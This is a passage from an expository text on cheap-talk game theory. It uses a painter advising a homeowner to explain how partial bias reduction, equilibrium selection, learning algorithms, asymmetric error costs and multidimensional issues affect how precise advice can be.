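| Painter | Lengths of the intervals, from the bottom up | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wants 0.01 less on large jobs | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14, 0.18, 0.18, 0.14, 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.00163 |
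| Wants 0.005 less on large jobs | 0.03, 0.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.17, 0.15, 0.13 | 0.00187 |

The loss rises by about 14 percent here rather than 25, so the approximation exaggerates the damage at this bias. (The second painter also has other equilibria with eight intervals, and their losses are higher. In games like this one the number of intervals no longer identifies the equilibrium.)

The ten intervals no longer hold with the second painter. For example, a house that needs 0.68 of a drum lies on a border in the first row. The lower message leads to an order of 0.59 and the higher to an order of 0.75. The first painter wants 0.67, which is 0.08 from each, so he is indifferent. The second wants 0.675, which is 0.075 from the higher order and 0.085 from the lower, so he would send the higher message. He would do the same for houses slightly below the border. The higher interval must therefore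 be longer, to make the higher order less attractive. The same happens at every border in the upper half, and the extra length accumulates toward the top.

The first painter's reluctance about large orders was thus useful because it offset the coarseness that his liking for larger orders had created in his reports of small jobs. A painter with less of that reluctance has interests closer to the homeowner's but is less believable when he reports a large job.

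Continuing the illustration shows that much depends on the balance between the two halves. In the table, "almost none" means a disagreement small enough to ignore.

| Extra wanted on small jobs | Reduction wanted on large jobs | Coarseness at 0, ½ and 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | β | 0, 4, 0 | 0.167β |
| β | β/2 | 0, 4, 2 | 0.208β |
| β | almost none | 0, 4, 4 | 0.250β |
| β/2 | β/2 | 0, 2, 0 | 0.083β |
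| almost none | β/2 | 2, 2, 0 | 0.125β |

Starting from the first row, reducing disagreement about only the large jobs steadily raises the loss. By the third row, the average disagreement has fallen by half and the loss has risen by half. Starting from the second row, reducing disagreement about the small jobs lowers the loss at first, to 0.083β when the two halves match. Reducing it further raises the loss again, because the communicable state has moved from the bottom of the range to the top. Communication now gets coarser as s falls from 1, and the disagreement about small jobs has become the useful one.

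### The general rule and the central banker

Dilmé proved a general version of this result, which covers any reduction of the bias that leaves its sign unchanged and doesn't move the communicable state, s*. If the bias points toward s* in the states where it shrinks, advice becomes coarser or stays the same in every state; if it points away, advice becomes more precise or stays the same. Advice can change only in states on the far side of the reduction from s*, because coarseness at a state s depends only on the bias between s* and s.

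The main application is a central bank that talks to investors. The state is the policy or level of investment that suits the economy at present, and investors want their decisions to match it. The bank also cares about a long-term goal, so it would like investors to respond less to temporary conditions. It has an inward bias, meaning that it wants higher investment than they do when the state is below the long-term goal and lower investment when the state is above it.

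Suppose the communicable state is at the bottom of the range, and a new governor takes over who worries as much as the old one about low states but less about high ones. The bank's announcements about low states stay as precise as before, because the governor's concerns there are unchanged. Its announcements about high states become vaguer, because if they stayed as precise, the new governor would overstate the state whenever it was high. Investors and the bank both end up worse off, even though the new governor's aims are closer to investors' aims than the old governor's were.

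A governor who is instead more relaxed about low states improves announcements across the whole range. But once the disagreement about low states shrinks enough, the communicable state jumps from the bottom of the range to the top, and further leniency does harm. Dilmé derives this from the model and doesn't test it on any bank's actual announcements. He does cite surveys in which economists describe steadying markets as one aim of central-bank communication, which makes an inward bias plausible.

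Dilmé points out that this result is consistent with Chen and Gordon's *Information Transmission in Nested Sender-Receiver Games* (2015), although the two appear to conflict. That paper gives conditions under which bringing the two parties' preferred actions closer together gives the principal more information and a higher payoff. If the agent's bias has the same sign in every state, the communicable state is at the end of the range that the bias points away from. A painter who always wants extra can therefore convey the smallest needs best. Because his bias points away from them in every state, any reduction of it helps, even one confined to a few kinds of house. A partial reduction can hurt only when the agent wants more than the principal in some states and less in others.

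### Which of two people should advise

The size of a disagreement is also a poor guide when an organization can choose who informs and who decides. Dilmé considers two workers on a joint project, one who learns how much effort it needs and another who sets the level of effort for both. Each wants effort to match the need but dislikes exerting it, one more than the other. The gap between their preferred levels grows in proportion to the need. Swapping their roles reverses the direction of the informed worker's bias but leaves the gap unchanged at every level of need.

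If the worker who minds effort less provides the information, the agent wants slightly more effort than the principal does. In the simplest version, where b(s) = s, the communicable state is 0, coarseness is 4s², and the loss is β/9. If the other worker provides the information, b(s) = −s. The communicable state is 1, where the disagreement is greatest, and coarseness is 4(1 − s²). The loss is 2β/9, twice as large.

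In the better arrangement, advice is most precise about projects that need little effort, where the two workers hardly disagree, so coarseness builds up slowly. In the worse arrangement, it builds up fastest right next to the communicable state and carries over to all the other projects. Dilmé proved that when states are evenly spread and the bias always moves in one direction as the state rises, the organization does at least as well with the assignment that makes the bias increase. Both workers benefit, because their losses are approximately equal.

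### Reducing the disagreement by the same factor everywhere

Whatever the shape of the bias, if the agent's disagreement with the principal shrinks by the same factor in every state, the loss from coarse advice shrinks by that factor too. For example, halving β·b(s) everywhere is the same as keeping the shape b(s) and replacing β with β/2. Coarseness c(s) depends only on the shape of the bias and the distribution of states, so it doesn't change, and neither does the communicable state. Biases that offset one another still do so in the same proportions. The loss, β times the average of c/12, therefore falls by half, as it does in the illustration between the first row (0.167β) and the fourth (0.083β).

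An organization can rarely reduce disagreement so evenly. For example, it may train an adviser on the cases where complaints are most common, or change his pay in a way that affects large jobs more than small ones. The general formula still limits the harm from an uneven change. Let B be the largest disagreement over actions in any state, and suppose the states are equally likely. Coarseness at s, multiplied by β, can't exceed 8B times the distance from s to the communicable state, and that distance averages at most ½. The principal's loss in an efficient equilibrium is therefore at most about B/3, the same as her loss with an agent who always wants B more than she does. Cutting the disagreement only in some states can raise her loss, but to no more than about a third of the largest remaining disagreement.

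## Which equilibrium is played when interests nearly coincide

When interests nearly coincide, the homeowner's loss depends far more on which equilibrium is played than on the bias. The bound of B/3 applies only if the two parties play an efficient equilibrium, and they may not. With a bias of 0.01, she loses 0.0033 in the best of the seven equilibria and 0.0833 under babbling, 25 times as much. With no bias, she loses nothing under full revelation and 0.0833 under babbling, and many other equilibria give losses in between.

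Economists usually assume that the most informative equilibrium is played because both parties expect to do better in it. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, don't find this reason compelling, because the painter advises the homeowner after he has seen the walls. If the house needs 0.45 of a drum of paint and his bias is 0.05, he wants the homeowner to order half a drum. The homeowner orders that amount in the babbling equilibrium, where the painter's advice carries no information. However small his bias, there is some house for which babbling gives him the order he wants most.

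The standard ways of ruling out implausible equilibria don't rule out babbling either. They restrict what a player may believe after hearing a message that no one was expected to send. But messages don't directly affect payoffs, so a babbling painter can send every possible message at random, which leaves no message unexpected.

### No incentive to separate

Chen and colleagues propose a condition called "no incentive to separate", which concerns only the lowest state, here a house that needs no paint. An equilibrium satisfies it if the agent in that state does at least as well as he would if the principal knew the state.

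With a bias of 0.05, the painter of such a house wants an order of 0.05. If the homeowner knew the truth she would order nothing, which would leave him 0.05 short. The game has three equilibria:

| Intervals | Order for a house that needs nothing | Distance from what the painter wants | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0233 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.0159 |

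Only the equilibrium with three intervals satisfies the condition. In the other two, the painter would rather have the size of the house known than be grouped with painters of larger houses.

The condition also selects the equilibrium with the most intervals at every other bias below ¼. The lowest order is ℓ₁/2, so the condition holds when ℓ₁ is at most 4b. Substituting the formula for ℓ₁ gives N(N + 1) ≥ 1/(2b), which is true exactly when N + 1 intervals don't fit.

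Chen and colleagues proved that in Crawford and Sobel's general model, if an equilibrium fails the condition, there is another equilibrium with one more interval. Equilibria with the most intervals therefore always satisfy the condition. They are the only ones that do under a regularity assumption, which says that if we build two sequences of intervals from the bottom and give one a longer first interval, all its later borders must be higher too. The uniform case satisfies this assumption.

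Even without regularity, if the agent always wants more than the principal, but by at most B, the first interval in any equilibrium that passes the test can't be longer than a small multiple of B. The later intervals must then also be short, by the rough argument used earlier for the general model. So every equilibrium that passes the test, not only the best one, approaches the team optimum as B shrinks.

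One reason to expect the condition to hold is that a painter has little to gain by pretending that a house needs no paint, so the homeowner has little reason to doubt him when he says so. Babbling survives only if she orders half a drum even after hearing this claim. Chen and colleagues also consider an agent who can prove that the state is no higher than its true value. An agent in the lowest state would use such proof to escape any equilibrium that fails the condition, even though the proof seems harmless because the principal worries about exaggeration.

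They also change the game slightly and let the change shrink to zero. In one version, there is a small chance that the agent is always honest and a small chance that the principal believes whatever she hears. In the second, lying slightly lowers the agent's payoff. The limiting equilibria satisfy the condition in both versions, but only if agents in higher states never make lower claims. The second version also requires that the principal never answer a higher claim with a lower action. Without such an assumption, every equilibrium of the original game, including babbling, can survive the small chance of honesty if the states, messages and actions are finite.

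### Deleting strategies in rounds

In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) build this ordering into the game. Messages have a fixed order from low to high, and both players must use monotonic strategies. The agent may not send a lower message in a higher state, and the principal may not answer a higher message with a lower action. The paper then deletes weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

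The simplest example is a team. The state is low or high with equal probability, and both players receive 2 if the principal's action matches it and 0 otherwise. With monotonic strategies, the agent can either tell the truth or babble, sending the same message in both states. Babbling earns 1 on average whatever the principal does. Telling the truth earns 2 if the principal follows the message and 1 if she ignores it, so it weakly dominates babbling. Following the message is likewise weakly dominant for the principal, and one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies eliminates babbling.

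Without the restriction, the principal might read "low" as high and "high" as low. Telling the truth would then yield a payoff of 0, so it would no longer dominate any other strategy. The restriction alone doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which the agent sends uninformative messages and the principal ignores them. We also have to delete dominated strategies.

Deletion takes more rounds when the agent is biased. Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with a bias of 0.05 and three messages, which we can call "a little," "some" and "a lot."

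In the first round, the homeowner takes "a lot" to mean that the need is in the top part of the range. Wherever the painter divides the range, the average need in the top part is at least 0.5, so any order below 0.5 after "a lot" is dominated. For the same reason, any order above 0.5 after "a little" is dominated.

In the second round, the painter takes this into account. "A lot" now brings at least 0.5, and "a little" brings at most 0.5. If a house needs less than 0.2, he wants less than 0.25, so he does at least as well saying "some" as saying "a lot," even if "some" brings him nothing. If a house needs more than 0.7, he wants more than 0.75, so he does at least as well saying "some" as saying "a little," even if "some" brings a full drum.

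The homeowner can now narrow her orders again, and continuing the arithmetic through further rounds gives the ranges below. The lower border separates "a little" from "some," and the upper border "some" from "a lot."

| After round | Lower border | Upper border | Order for "a little" | Order for "some" | Order for "a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 1 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |
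| 4 | 0 to 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.875 | 0 to 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.85 | 0.60 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.025 to 0.444 | 0.35 to 0.775 | 0 to 0.275 | 0.15 to 0.713 | 0.65 to 0.938 |
| Limit | 0.133 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.733 |

The limit is the equilibrium with three intervals. Gordon and colleagues proved that only the most informative equilibrium survives if the agent's bias is always upward, the regularity condition holds, and there are enough messages. The result also appears in a later version of the paper (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2024).

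If there are more messages than intervals, the agent uses only the highest ones. A painter with ten words for quantities and a bias of 0.05 would use only the top three, describing even the smallest jobs with the eighth word. The painter would avoid the seven lower words because the homeowner would take them as evidence that the house needs nothing.

The players can also reach this equilibrium without working through the deletions, if each one plays a best response in every period to what the other did in the period before. Play that starts from the lowest possible strategies rises to the equilibrium, and play that starts from the highest falls to it. Play from any other starting point stays between these two paths, so it reaches the same equilibrium. When regularity fails and several equilibria satisfy "no incentive to separate," the outcome can depend on where the players start.

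Convergence can be slow, especially when the bias b is small. In the example, each pair of rounds eventually removes a quarter of the remaining range. With a bias of 0.01 and seven messages, each pair removes only about 5 percent. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/b. As interests get closer, the best equilibrium improves, but the players need more reasoning or practice to reach it.

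In his earlier work on repeated best responses, Gordon found an exception to the rule that the stable equilibrium is the one with the most intervals. If the agent plays down extreme states, the stable equilibrium may have one interval fewer than the maximum, and it always does if the game is also symmetric around the middle state. When the bias is small and there are many intervals, losing one lowers payoffs only slightly.

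### Whether the players already share a language

An obvious objection is that the argument assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Two people who agree that "a lot" means more than "some," and who know that they will both act accordingly, already share a language. The assumption even covers words that nobody uses. Babbling unravels because, even if every painter says "some," the homeowner must still take "a little" to indicate the lowest possible need.

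Gordon and colleagues accept that the order of messages comes from outside the game, but reply that words have commonly accepted meanings, which are missing from a theory where meaning arises only within an equilibrium. Their assumption is also weaker than literal belief, since it fixes only the order of the messages and the homeowner can still discount them. This assumption alone doesn't rule out any equilibrium outcome, because the players can reproduce each one, including babbling, with monotonic strategies.

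This is a good answer for a painter and a homeowner who both speak English. It is less convincing for parties who have to develop a code from nothing, or for a homeowner so suspicious that she ignores everything the painter says. The authors also acknowledge that repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies predicts behavior poorly in some well-known games, and that the result can depend on the order of deletion. They proved that the order doesn't matter for a modified form of dominance, which judges the response to each message separately, but only conjecture that the same holds for the ordinary form.

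### A test that every equilibrium fails

Joseph Farrell's 1993 concept of neologism-proofness also relies on a shared language but gives a different answer. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the agent can always make a new claim of the form "the state is in this set." The principal should believe the claim if the agent would gain from being believed in exactly the states in that set. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no claim meets this condition.

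Every equilibrium in which the agent with the lowest state would rather have the principal know it fails this test. The informative equilibrium can also fail, because an agent can make a credible claim that the state is high. With a bias of 0.05 and three intervals, the homeowner orders 0.733 for any house that needs more than 0.467. Suppose a painter tells her that the house needs at least 0.756. If she believes him, she orders 0.878, the middle of the range from 0.756 to 1. The painter of a house that needs exactly 0.756 wants 0.806, which is equally far from both orders. The claim benefits all painters of larger houses and no others, so it is credible by Farrell's standard.

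This problem persists as the bias shrinks. Chen and colleagues note that in the uniform case, no equilibrium passes the test when more than one exists, which is true at every positive bias below ¼. At zero bias, full revelation passes because the painter already gets exactly what he wants.

This failure becomes less serious as interests converge, because no painter in the most informative equilibrium can gain more than about 2b from any new claim. In the example, the equilibrium fails because some painters want to reveal more than it allows, and their credible claim adds a distinction, so the test doesn't show that play would move toward babbling. Other tests based on the credibility of messages disagree, with one eliminating every equilibrium in the uniform case, as Farrell's does, and another eliminating none.

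### What learning algorithms do

Researchers have also had algorithms play the game to see whether advice emerges when the players start with no common language. In several early studies, agents with identical interests learned to communicate, but results for agents with conflicting interests were mostly negative. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) cites *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) as an important exception. In that study, neural networks learned to communicate despite a biased sender, but they played on a circle of states. Theorists have not fully described the equilibria of that game, so there was no benchmark for how much the networks should have communicated.

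Condorelli and Furlan used much simpler learners in the original game. They used six states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with six messages and eleven actions. The sender estimated the payoff from each message in each state, and the receiver estimated the payoff from each action after each message. Both usually chose the option with the highest estimated payoff, and they experimented less over time. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

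All the runs converged, and most reached an equilibrium. Even at the worst biases, a player could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to a best response. At intermediate biases, the learners transmitted as much information as in the best equilibrium, or as much as in the second-best when the sender was almost indifferent between the two.

This is evidence against babbling, since the learners began with random estimates and no agreed meanings. It is weaker evidence about very small biases. With states 0.2 apart, full revelation is still an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, and Condorelli and Furlan describe behavior in that range as more nuanced.

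Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, obtained proofs as well as simulations by letting only the sender learn. Their receiver knows the sender's current strategy, including how often it experiments, and always responds optimally. With no bias, babbling is unstable. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in a certain state, the receiver's response to that message moves slightly toward that state. The message then gives the sender a higher payoff in that state, so the sender uses it there more often.

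Learning can leave a small loss even in a team, where the sender has no bias. In simulations with 21 states, every run without bias ended with at least 98 percent of the value of perfect information, which matches the proven minimum, but none ended at full revelation. The median was 98.6 percent for senders that started by babbling and 99.5 percent for those that started with full revelation. While the sender is still experimenting, the receiver knows that any message might be an accident, so she shifts her action toward the middle. The sender learns to exaggerate to compensate, and neighboring states near the two ends start to share messages.

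Calvano and colleagues proved that the sender's strategy never settles at any equilibrium when the bias exceeds half the step between states. In their simulations, at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender uses the same messages across the highest states, and in each lower state keeps switching to the message of a higher state. Eventually the sender uses the lowest message only by accident, so the receiver treats it as uninformative and chooses a middling action. The sender then adopts that message in middling states, and the cycle continues. Both players still do better on average than in the best equilibrium.

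This seems to contradict Gordon and colleagues, whose players always converge. One important difference is that an unused low message still indicates a low state in the monotonic game, whereas here it comes to mean "average." But a little shared meaning may not stop the cycles. Calvano and colleagues saw the same broad patterns when they added a small penalty for departing from the natural meaning of messages, or some receivers who took messages literally.

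Their results also depend on a receiver who keeps up with every change in the sender's language. They conjecture that a slower receiver would get less information and that communication might even collapse into babbling. When there is no bias, reducing the sender's experimentation very slowly nearly always leads to full revelation, but when there is a bias, slowing the reduction eventually lowers the sender's payoff. A designer who isn't sure whether the two parties' interests coincide exactly therefore can't choose one speed that is best in both cases.

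## Close preferences that still defeat communication

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the best equilibrium becomes nearly perfect as the painter's interests approach the homeowner's, but the proofs need payoffs that are smooth around the peak, and the model has only one issue to report on. Spector (2002), in *Failure of communication despite close preferences*, shows that in a particular class of advice games communication may fail even when the two parties' preferences are very close. Spector had proved the convergence theorem two years earlier, so these games must lie outside its assumptions. Other work shows that both smoothness and the single issue matter.

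### A painter who fears running short

Suppose the homeowner's loss now equals the distance between the order and the need, so she loses 0.1 if the order is a tenth of a drum too large or too small. The painter minds a shortage twice as much as a surplus, perhaps because running out means a second trip to the shop. He loses 0.2 if the order is a tenth short and 0.1 if it is a tenth over. He still has no bias, since both of them want the order to equal the need. Dilmé's *Skewed Information Transmission* uses these payoffs, and the numbers below are an illustration based on them.

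With no bias, full revelation is still an equilibrium, but vague messages create a disagreement of their own. If the homeowner knows only that the need lies in some interval, she orders the midpoint. With the same information, the painter would order two-thirds of the way up, so that he runs short in only one case out of three. Their preferred orders therefore differ by a sixth of the interval's length. With smooth payoffs, such a disagreement hardly matters in short intervals, but with a kink at the peak it stays at a sixth of the length however short the interval is.

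Now give the painter an upward bias b as well, so that he wants s + b. Take a house on the border between two intervals, the lower one of length x and the upper one of length y. The lower message leaves him x/2 + b short, which costs him x + 2b. The higher message brings y/2 − b too much, which costs him just that. He is indifferent when

y/2 − b = x + 2b, or y = 2x + 6b.

Each interval is more than twice as long as the one below it. The intervals below the top one are therefore less than a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of its length, going down. Together they are shorter than the top interval, so it covers more than half the range for any positive b and any number of intervals.

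No other kind of equilibrium is finer. The comparison that earlier put any two orders 2b apart now puts them at least 3b apart, so only finitely many orders can occur, and the houses that lead to each order form an interval.

The table shows the best equilibrium for three biases. The last column gives the homeowner's average error with a painter who has the same bias but minds both errors equally.

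| Upward bias b | Intervals | Longest interval | Average error | Average error if he minds both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.601 | 0.112 | 0.047 |
| 0.001 | 7 | 0.519 | 0.089 | 0.015 |
| 0.000001 | 17 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.0005 |

With a bias of 0.01, the homeowner orders 0.70 of a drum for every house that needs more than 0.40. Cutting the bias to 0.000001 divides the advice into thirteen more intervals, but nearly all of them cover small jobs, so it barely helps with the large ones. When the advice carries no information (babbling), her average error is 0.25 of a drum. As the bias approaches zero, her average error under the best advice is still 1/12 of a drum, a third of the error under babbling.

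When b is zero, coarse equilibria exist alongside full revelation, one for each number of intervals, with each interval twice as long as the one below it. Even the smallest upward bias eliminates full revelation and leaves only equilibria close to the coarse ones. Dilmé obtains the same limit with a bias that is proportional to the need and so shrinks to zero for the smallest jobs.

### When the bias points the other way

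A downward bias does not have this effect. Suppose the painter wants d less than the house needs, perhaps because he must carry the paint upstairs, but still minds a shortage twice as much as a surplus. At a border, he ends up x/2 − d short if he sends the lower message, a loss of x − 2d, and has y/2 + d too much if he sends the higher one. He is indifferent when y = 2x − 6d.

If x is 6d, y is 6d too, so every interval can have the same length. More generally, Dilmé notes that an equilibrium with N equal intervals exists whenever 1/(6d) is a whole number N. With d = 1/600, the 100 intervals are each a hundredth of a drum long, and the homeowner's average error is 0.0025. If he minded both errors equally, a bias of the same size would leave her with an average error of about 0.019.

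The painter's wish for less paint offsets his fear of a shortage. If 1/(6d) isn't a whole number, there is an equilibrium in which no interval is longer than 6d, and the number of intervals is 1/(6d) rounded up. When d is 0.01, for example, this equilibrium has 17 intervals and an average error of 0.015, compared with 0.112 for an upward bias of the same size. Babbling and other coarse equilibria still exist, so a downward bias allows precise advice but doesn't guarantee it.

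### Imperfect measurement

An unbiased painter who can't measure the need exactly is, in effect, biased upward. Suppose his readings are accurate to within 0.03 of a drum and he reads 0.30, so that the true need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.33. The homeowner would want to order 0.30, but the painter would want 0.31 to guard against a shortage, a disagreement one third the size of the measurement error that produced it.

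A better instrument shrinks this disagreement but doesn't make the advice precise. Among intervals longer than the full width of the uncertainty (0.06 here), each is twice as long as the one below it. Dilmé proved that as the noise shrinks, every equilibrium approaches one of the coarse equilibria of the game without noise. The top interval still covers about half the range or more. Full revelation returns only if measurement is perfect and the bias is exactly zero.

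### How general the problem is

*Communication between unbiased agents* (Dilmé 2023) considers two parties who agree on the best action in every state. As the number of available messages grows, advice approaches full revelation if and only if both parties weigh small upward errors against small downward errors in the same way. If they weigh them differently, an arbitrarily small bias or amount of noise may make advice very coarse in every equilibrium, even with infinitely many messages.

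A difference in relative costs around a single state is enough to block fine advice with finitely many messages. If all the intervals near that state were very short, then moving away from it in one direction, each would be shorter than the last by at least a fixed proportion. Their total length would then be too short to reach the end of the range.

Such differences arise easily between people who want the same result. In one of Dilmé's applications, two managers share a firm's profit equally. One forecasts demand, and the other chooses output and spends extra time and effort on each unit. If the price is 1, materials cost 0.40 per unit and the producer's time and effort carry a private cost of 0.10 per unit, a missed sale costs the forecaster 0.30 and an unsold unit costs her 0.20. These figures are reversed for the producer. Both would match output to demand if they knew it, yet each interval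 in the forecaster's reports must be 2.25 times as long as the one below. If her forecasts contain even a tiny error, the top interval covers at least about five-ninths of the range.

Dilmé concludes that firms should try to align the relative weight employees put on different mistakes, as well as their objectives. Similarly, a prime minister may prefer a minister who has a different ideal policy but weighs mistakes much as the prime minister does over one who has the same ideal policy but weighs mistakes differently. In the paint example, a painter who fears shortages twice as much as surpluses and has a negligible upward bias is about as useful as one who minds both errors equally and wants an extra 0.03 of a drum.

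Real payoffs may be slightly rounded at the peak, in which case the convergence theorems apply. But the theorems may be of little use unless the bias is extremely small. Suppose the painter minds shortages more than surpluses only when the error exceeds a hundredth of a drum. As long as no order misses by more than that, the intervals grow by 4b at each border, as in the original example. Since the longest interval is about √(8b), this requires a bias of about 0.00005 or less. With a larger bias, some orders miss by more than a hundredth, and the intervals begin to double.

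### Agreement on most issues but not all

An adviser may share the principal's goals on every issue except one. Suppose the homeowner orders filler as well as paint. The painter wants extra paint but exactly the right amount of filler. If a house's need for filler is unrelated to its need for paint, he can truthfully report how much filler it needs, because his report won't affect the paint order.

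The issues a sender reports on are usually related, and *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) shows that this limits communication. For example, rough walls tend to need more filler and more paint. A homeowner who hears that the walls need a lot of filler will also order more paint, so a painter who wants more paint ordered has a reason to exaggerate the filler.

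A simple calculation illustrates how the disagreement spreads. Let the need for filler be anywhere from 0 to 1 tub with equal probability, and let both people's losses be the squared errors on the two orders added together. The painter has inspected only the filler, and each extra tub needed raises the expected need for paint by r drums. He wants B more paint than the house needs. If he raises her estimate of the filler by m, the paint order rises by rm, so he chooses m to minimize m² + (rm − B)². The answer is

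m = rB/(1 + r²).

This is his effective bias about filler, even though they agree completely on how much filler to use. With r = ½ and B = 0.1, the bias is 0.04, so he can distinguish at most four intervals. With B = 0.625, it reaches ¼, and he can't credibly tell her anything about filler. A large enough disagreement about paint prevents any advice about filler, however weak the link between the two issues. A small disagreement about paint does limited harm here, since the effective bias never exceeds half of B.

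A painter who has inspected both the filler and the paint could try a comparison such as "a lot of filler but not much paint." In Levy and Razin's main model, as Kazıklı and colleagues describe it, the agent cares about one issue only when he is indifferent about the other. If the painter puts paint first and always wants more of it, every message he uses must lead to the same paint order, because otherwise he would always send the message that brings the most paint.

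He can therefore divide houses by their need for filler only if the average need for paint is the same in every group. If that average rises steadily with the need for filler, no such division exists and he can convey nothing. If the average is high for houses that need very little or very much filler and lower for those in between, one dividing line can work, which lets him send two messages.

*Supplement to “On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk”* (Levy and Razin, 2007) extends the bound to agents who have an ideal action on both issues, as the painter does in the earlier examples. If the conflict is large enough, a fixed number of actions accounts for all but an arbitrarily small part of the probability. That number depends on the distribution of states.

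Levy and Razin argue in their working paper *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that when the conflict is very large, a slight change in the distribution of states, the weights on the issues or the direction of the conflict destroys any informative equilibrium. They also note that informative equilibria exist when the conflict is small. Their results are therefore a reason not to judge whether two people can communicate by the number of issues on which they agree, but they don't show that a slight disagreement on one issue prevents advice on the rest.

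One of these special cases involves two independent needs that follow the same normal distribution. With squared errors, the combination of needs on which the parties agree is independent of the combination on which they disagree, whatever the direction of the bias. The agent can therefore reveal the first exactly without affecting what the principal believes about the second. Kazıklı and colleagues show that, when independent needs share a common distribution, equilibria of this kind exist for some directions of the bias only if that distribution is normal, while for others it only has to be symmetric.

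### Credible comparisons from a biased expert

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about experts with very strong biases. Their expert ranks the principal's possible estimates the same way whatever the truth is, and the principal knows this ranking. An expert who always wants a higher estimate can't credibly report on a single issue, but with two or more issues, the expert can always make some credible comparison.

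In their example, a news network has private information about two political scandals. The network gains from making either scandal look serious, and it can gain four times as much from the first as from the second. Each scandal's seriousness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the possibilities form a square. A line through the center divides the square in two, and the network reports only which side contains the true pair of values. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the meanings of the two reports, which reverses the network's preference between them. At some angle along the way, the network must be indifferent between the reports, so it has no reason to lie.

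We can calculate the estimates at that angle:

| Report | Estimate for the first scandal | Estimate for the second scandal |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plays up the first | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Plays up the second | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Four times the first estimate plus the second is 2.5 in every row. The audience can believe a claim that plays up the more profitable scandal because the claim shifts their opinion of that scandal only slightly and greatly reduces their concern about the other.

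The rotation argument works for any continuous preferences of this kind, and for any distribution that gives every part of the square some probability. If the expert's payoff is linear in the estimates, as the network's is, increasingly detailed comparisons can reveal almost everything except along one dimension.

Levy and Razin disagree with Chakraborty and Harbaugh less than it seems. Levy and Razin's agent wants something different in each state, unlike the network, which always wants the same thing. Chakraborty and Harbaugh acknowledge that comparisons can fail in a model like Levy and Razin's when preferences or probabilities are too lopsided. They add that as the agent's biases on all issues grow in a fixed ratio, his preferences approach those of an expert like the network, and his incentive to depart from the comparative equilibrium shrinks to zero.

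However, the incentive may be positive at every finite bias, and the network's indifference is the kind of tie that worried Wolitzky. The practical value of comparisons therefore depends on whether real advisers respond to very small gains.

### Which kind of closeness matters

The kinked example shows that close ideal actions aren't always enough for communication, and Dilmé suggests that the bias is the wrong measure of misalignment in some settings.

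The payoff gap, ε, is a better measure in that example. To compare the payoffs fairly, we set the value of a correct order to zero for both people and scale the painter's payoff to match the homeowner's as closely as possible. If he minds a shortage twice as much as a surplus, their payoffs still differ by up to a third. Their payoffs therefore aren't close, even though their ideal actions are identical. As an upward bias vanishes, the homeowner's average error in the best equilibrium approaches a quarter of ε, and this also holds for milder asymmetries.

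| Cost of a shortage relative to a surplus | Payoff gap | Average error | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| 1.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

A difference in relative costs does little harm if it applies only to tiny errors. Suppose the painter double-counts only the first η (eta) of any shortage, so his payoff is always within η of hers. With a negligible upward bias, each interval is at first twice as long as the one below, but once the intervals are longer than 2η, each is only about 2η longer than the one below. The longest covers about 2√η, or 0.02 when η is 0.0001.

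In these paint examples, the loss disappears if the whole payoff functions converge, but the number-picking game showed that this doesn't hold for all games.

Asking the painter what he would order for houses of known size wouldn't reveal his fear of shortages, because he and the homeowner would agree every time. But for a house neither had seen, she would order half a drum and he would order two-thirds.

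## Small doubts about how biased the agent is

A real homeowner rarely knows exactly how the painter's preferences differ from hers, but the models so far assume that she does. They also assume that the bias is common knowledge, meaning that both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

She may be certain that the painter's bias is between −0.01 and 0.01 of a drum without knowing the exact figure. Or she may think he almost certainly wants what she wants, but that there is a one percent chance a paint shop is paying him to sell as much as possible. Both doubts are small, but they do harm in different ways.

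### When both people share the same doubt

Not knowing the exact value of a small bias can be harmless. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.01 or −0.01, both people know these odds, and only the painter knows which it is. He can name the amount he wants, and she can order it. His figure is as likely to be too high as too low, so she has no reason to adjust it, and he has no reason to name a different one because he gets what he wants.

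The homeowner then loses 0.0001, compared with 0.0033 when she knows that he wants 0.01 extra. Her doubt helps because it removes her reason to discount what he says. His advice has to be coarser near the ends of the range, where his report would reveal the direction of his bias.

This works because the two people agree on the odds, and each knows that the other does. Miura and Yamashita (2018), in *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*, study what happens without that agreement. They keep the squared-error payoffs and a single issue, so the causes of failure under a known bias, such as kinked payoffs, are absent. It is common knowledge that the bias lies between −ε and ε, where ε can be as small as we like. (Here ε bounds the bias, not the payoff gap.) But the two people may hold different beliefs about where in this range the bias lies, and about what the other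 believes.

### Exaggerating and discounting

The motivating example is a letter of recommendation. A sincere referee who thinks a candidate is "very good" may worry that the employer will discount the praise, and so write "extremely good." An employer who expects this has more reason to discount, which gives the next referee more reason to exaggerate.

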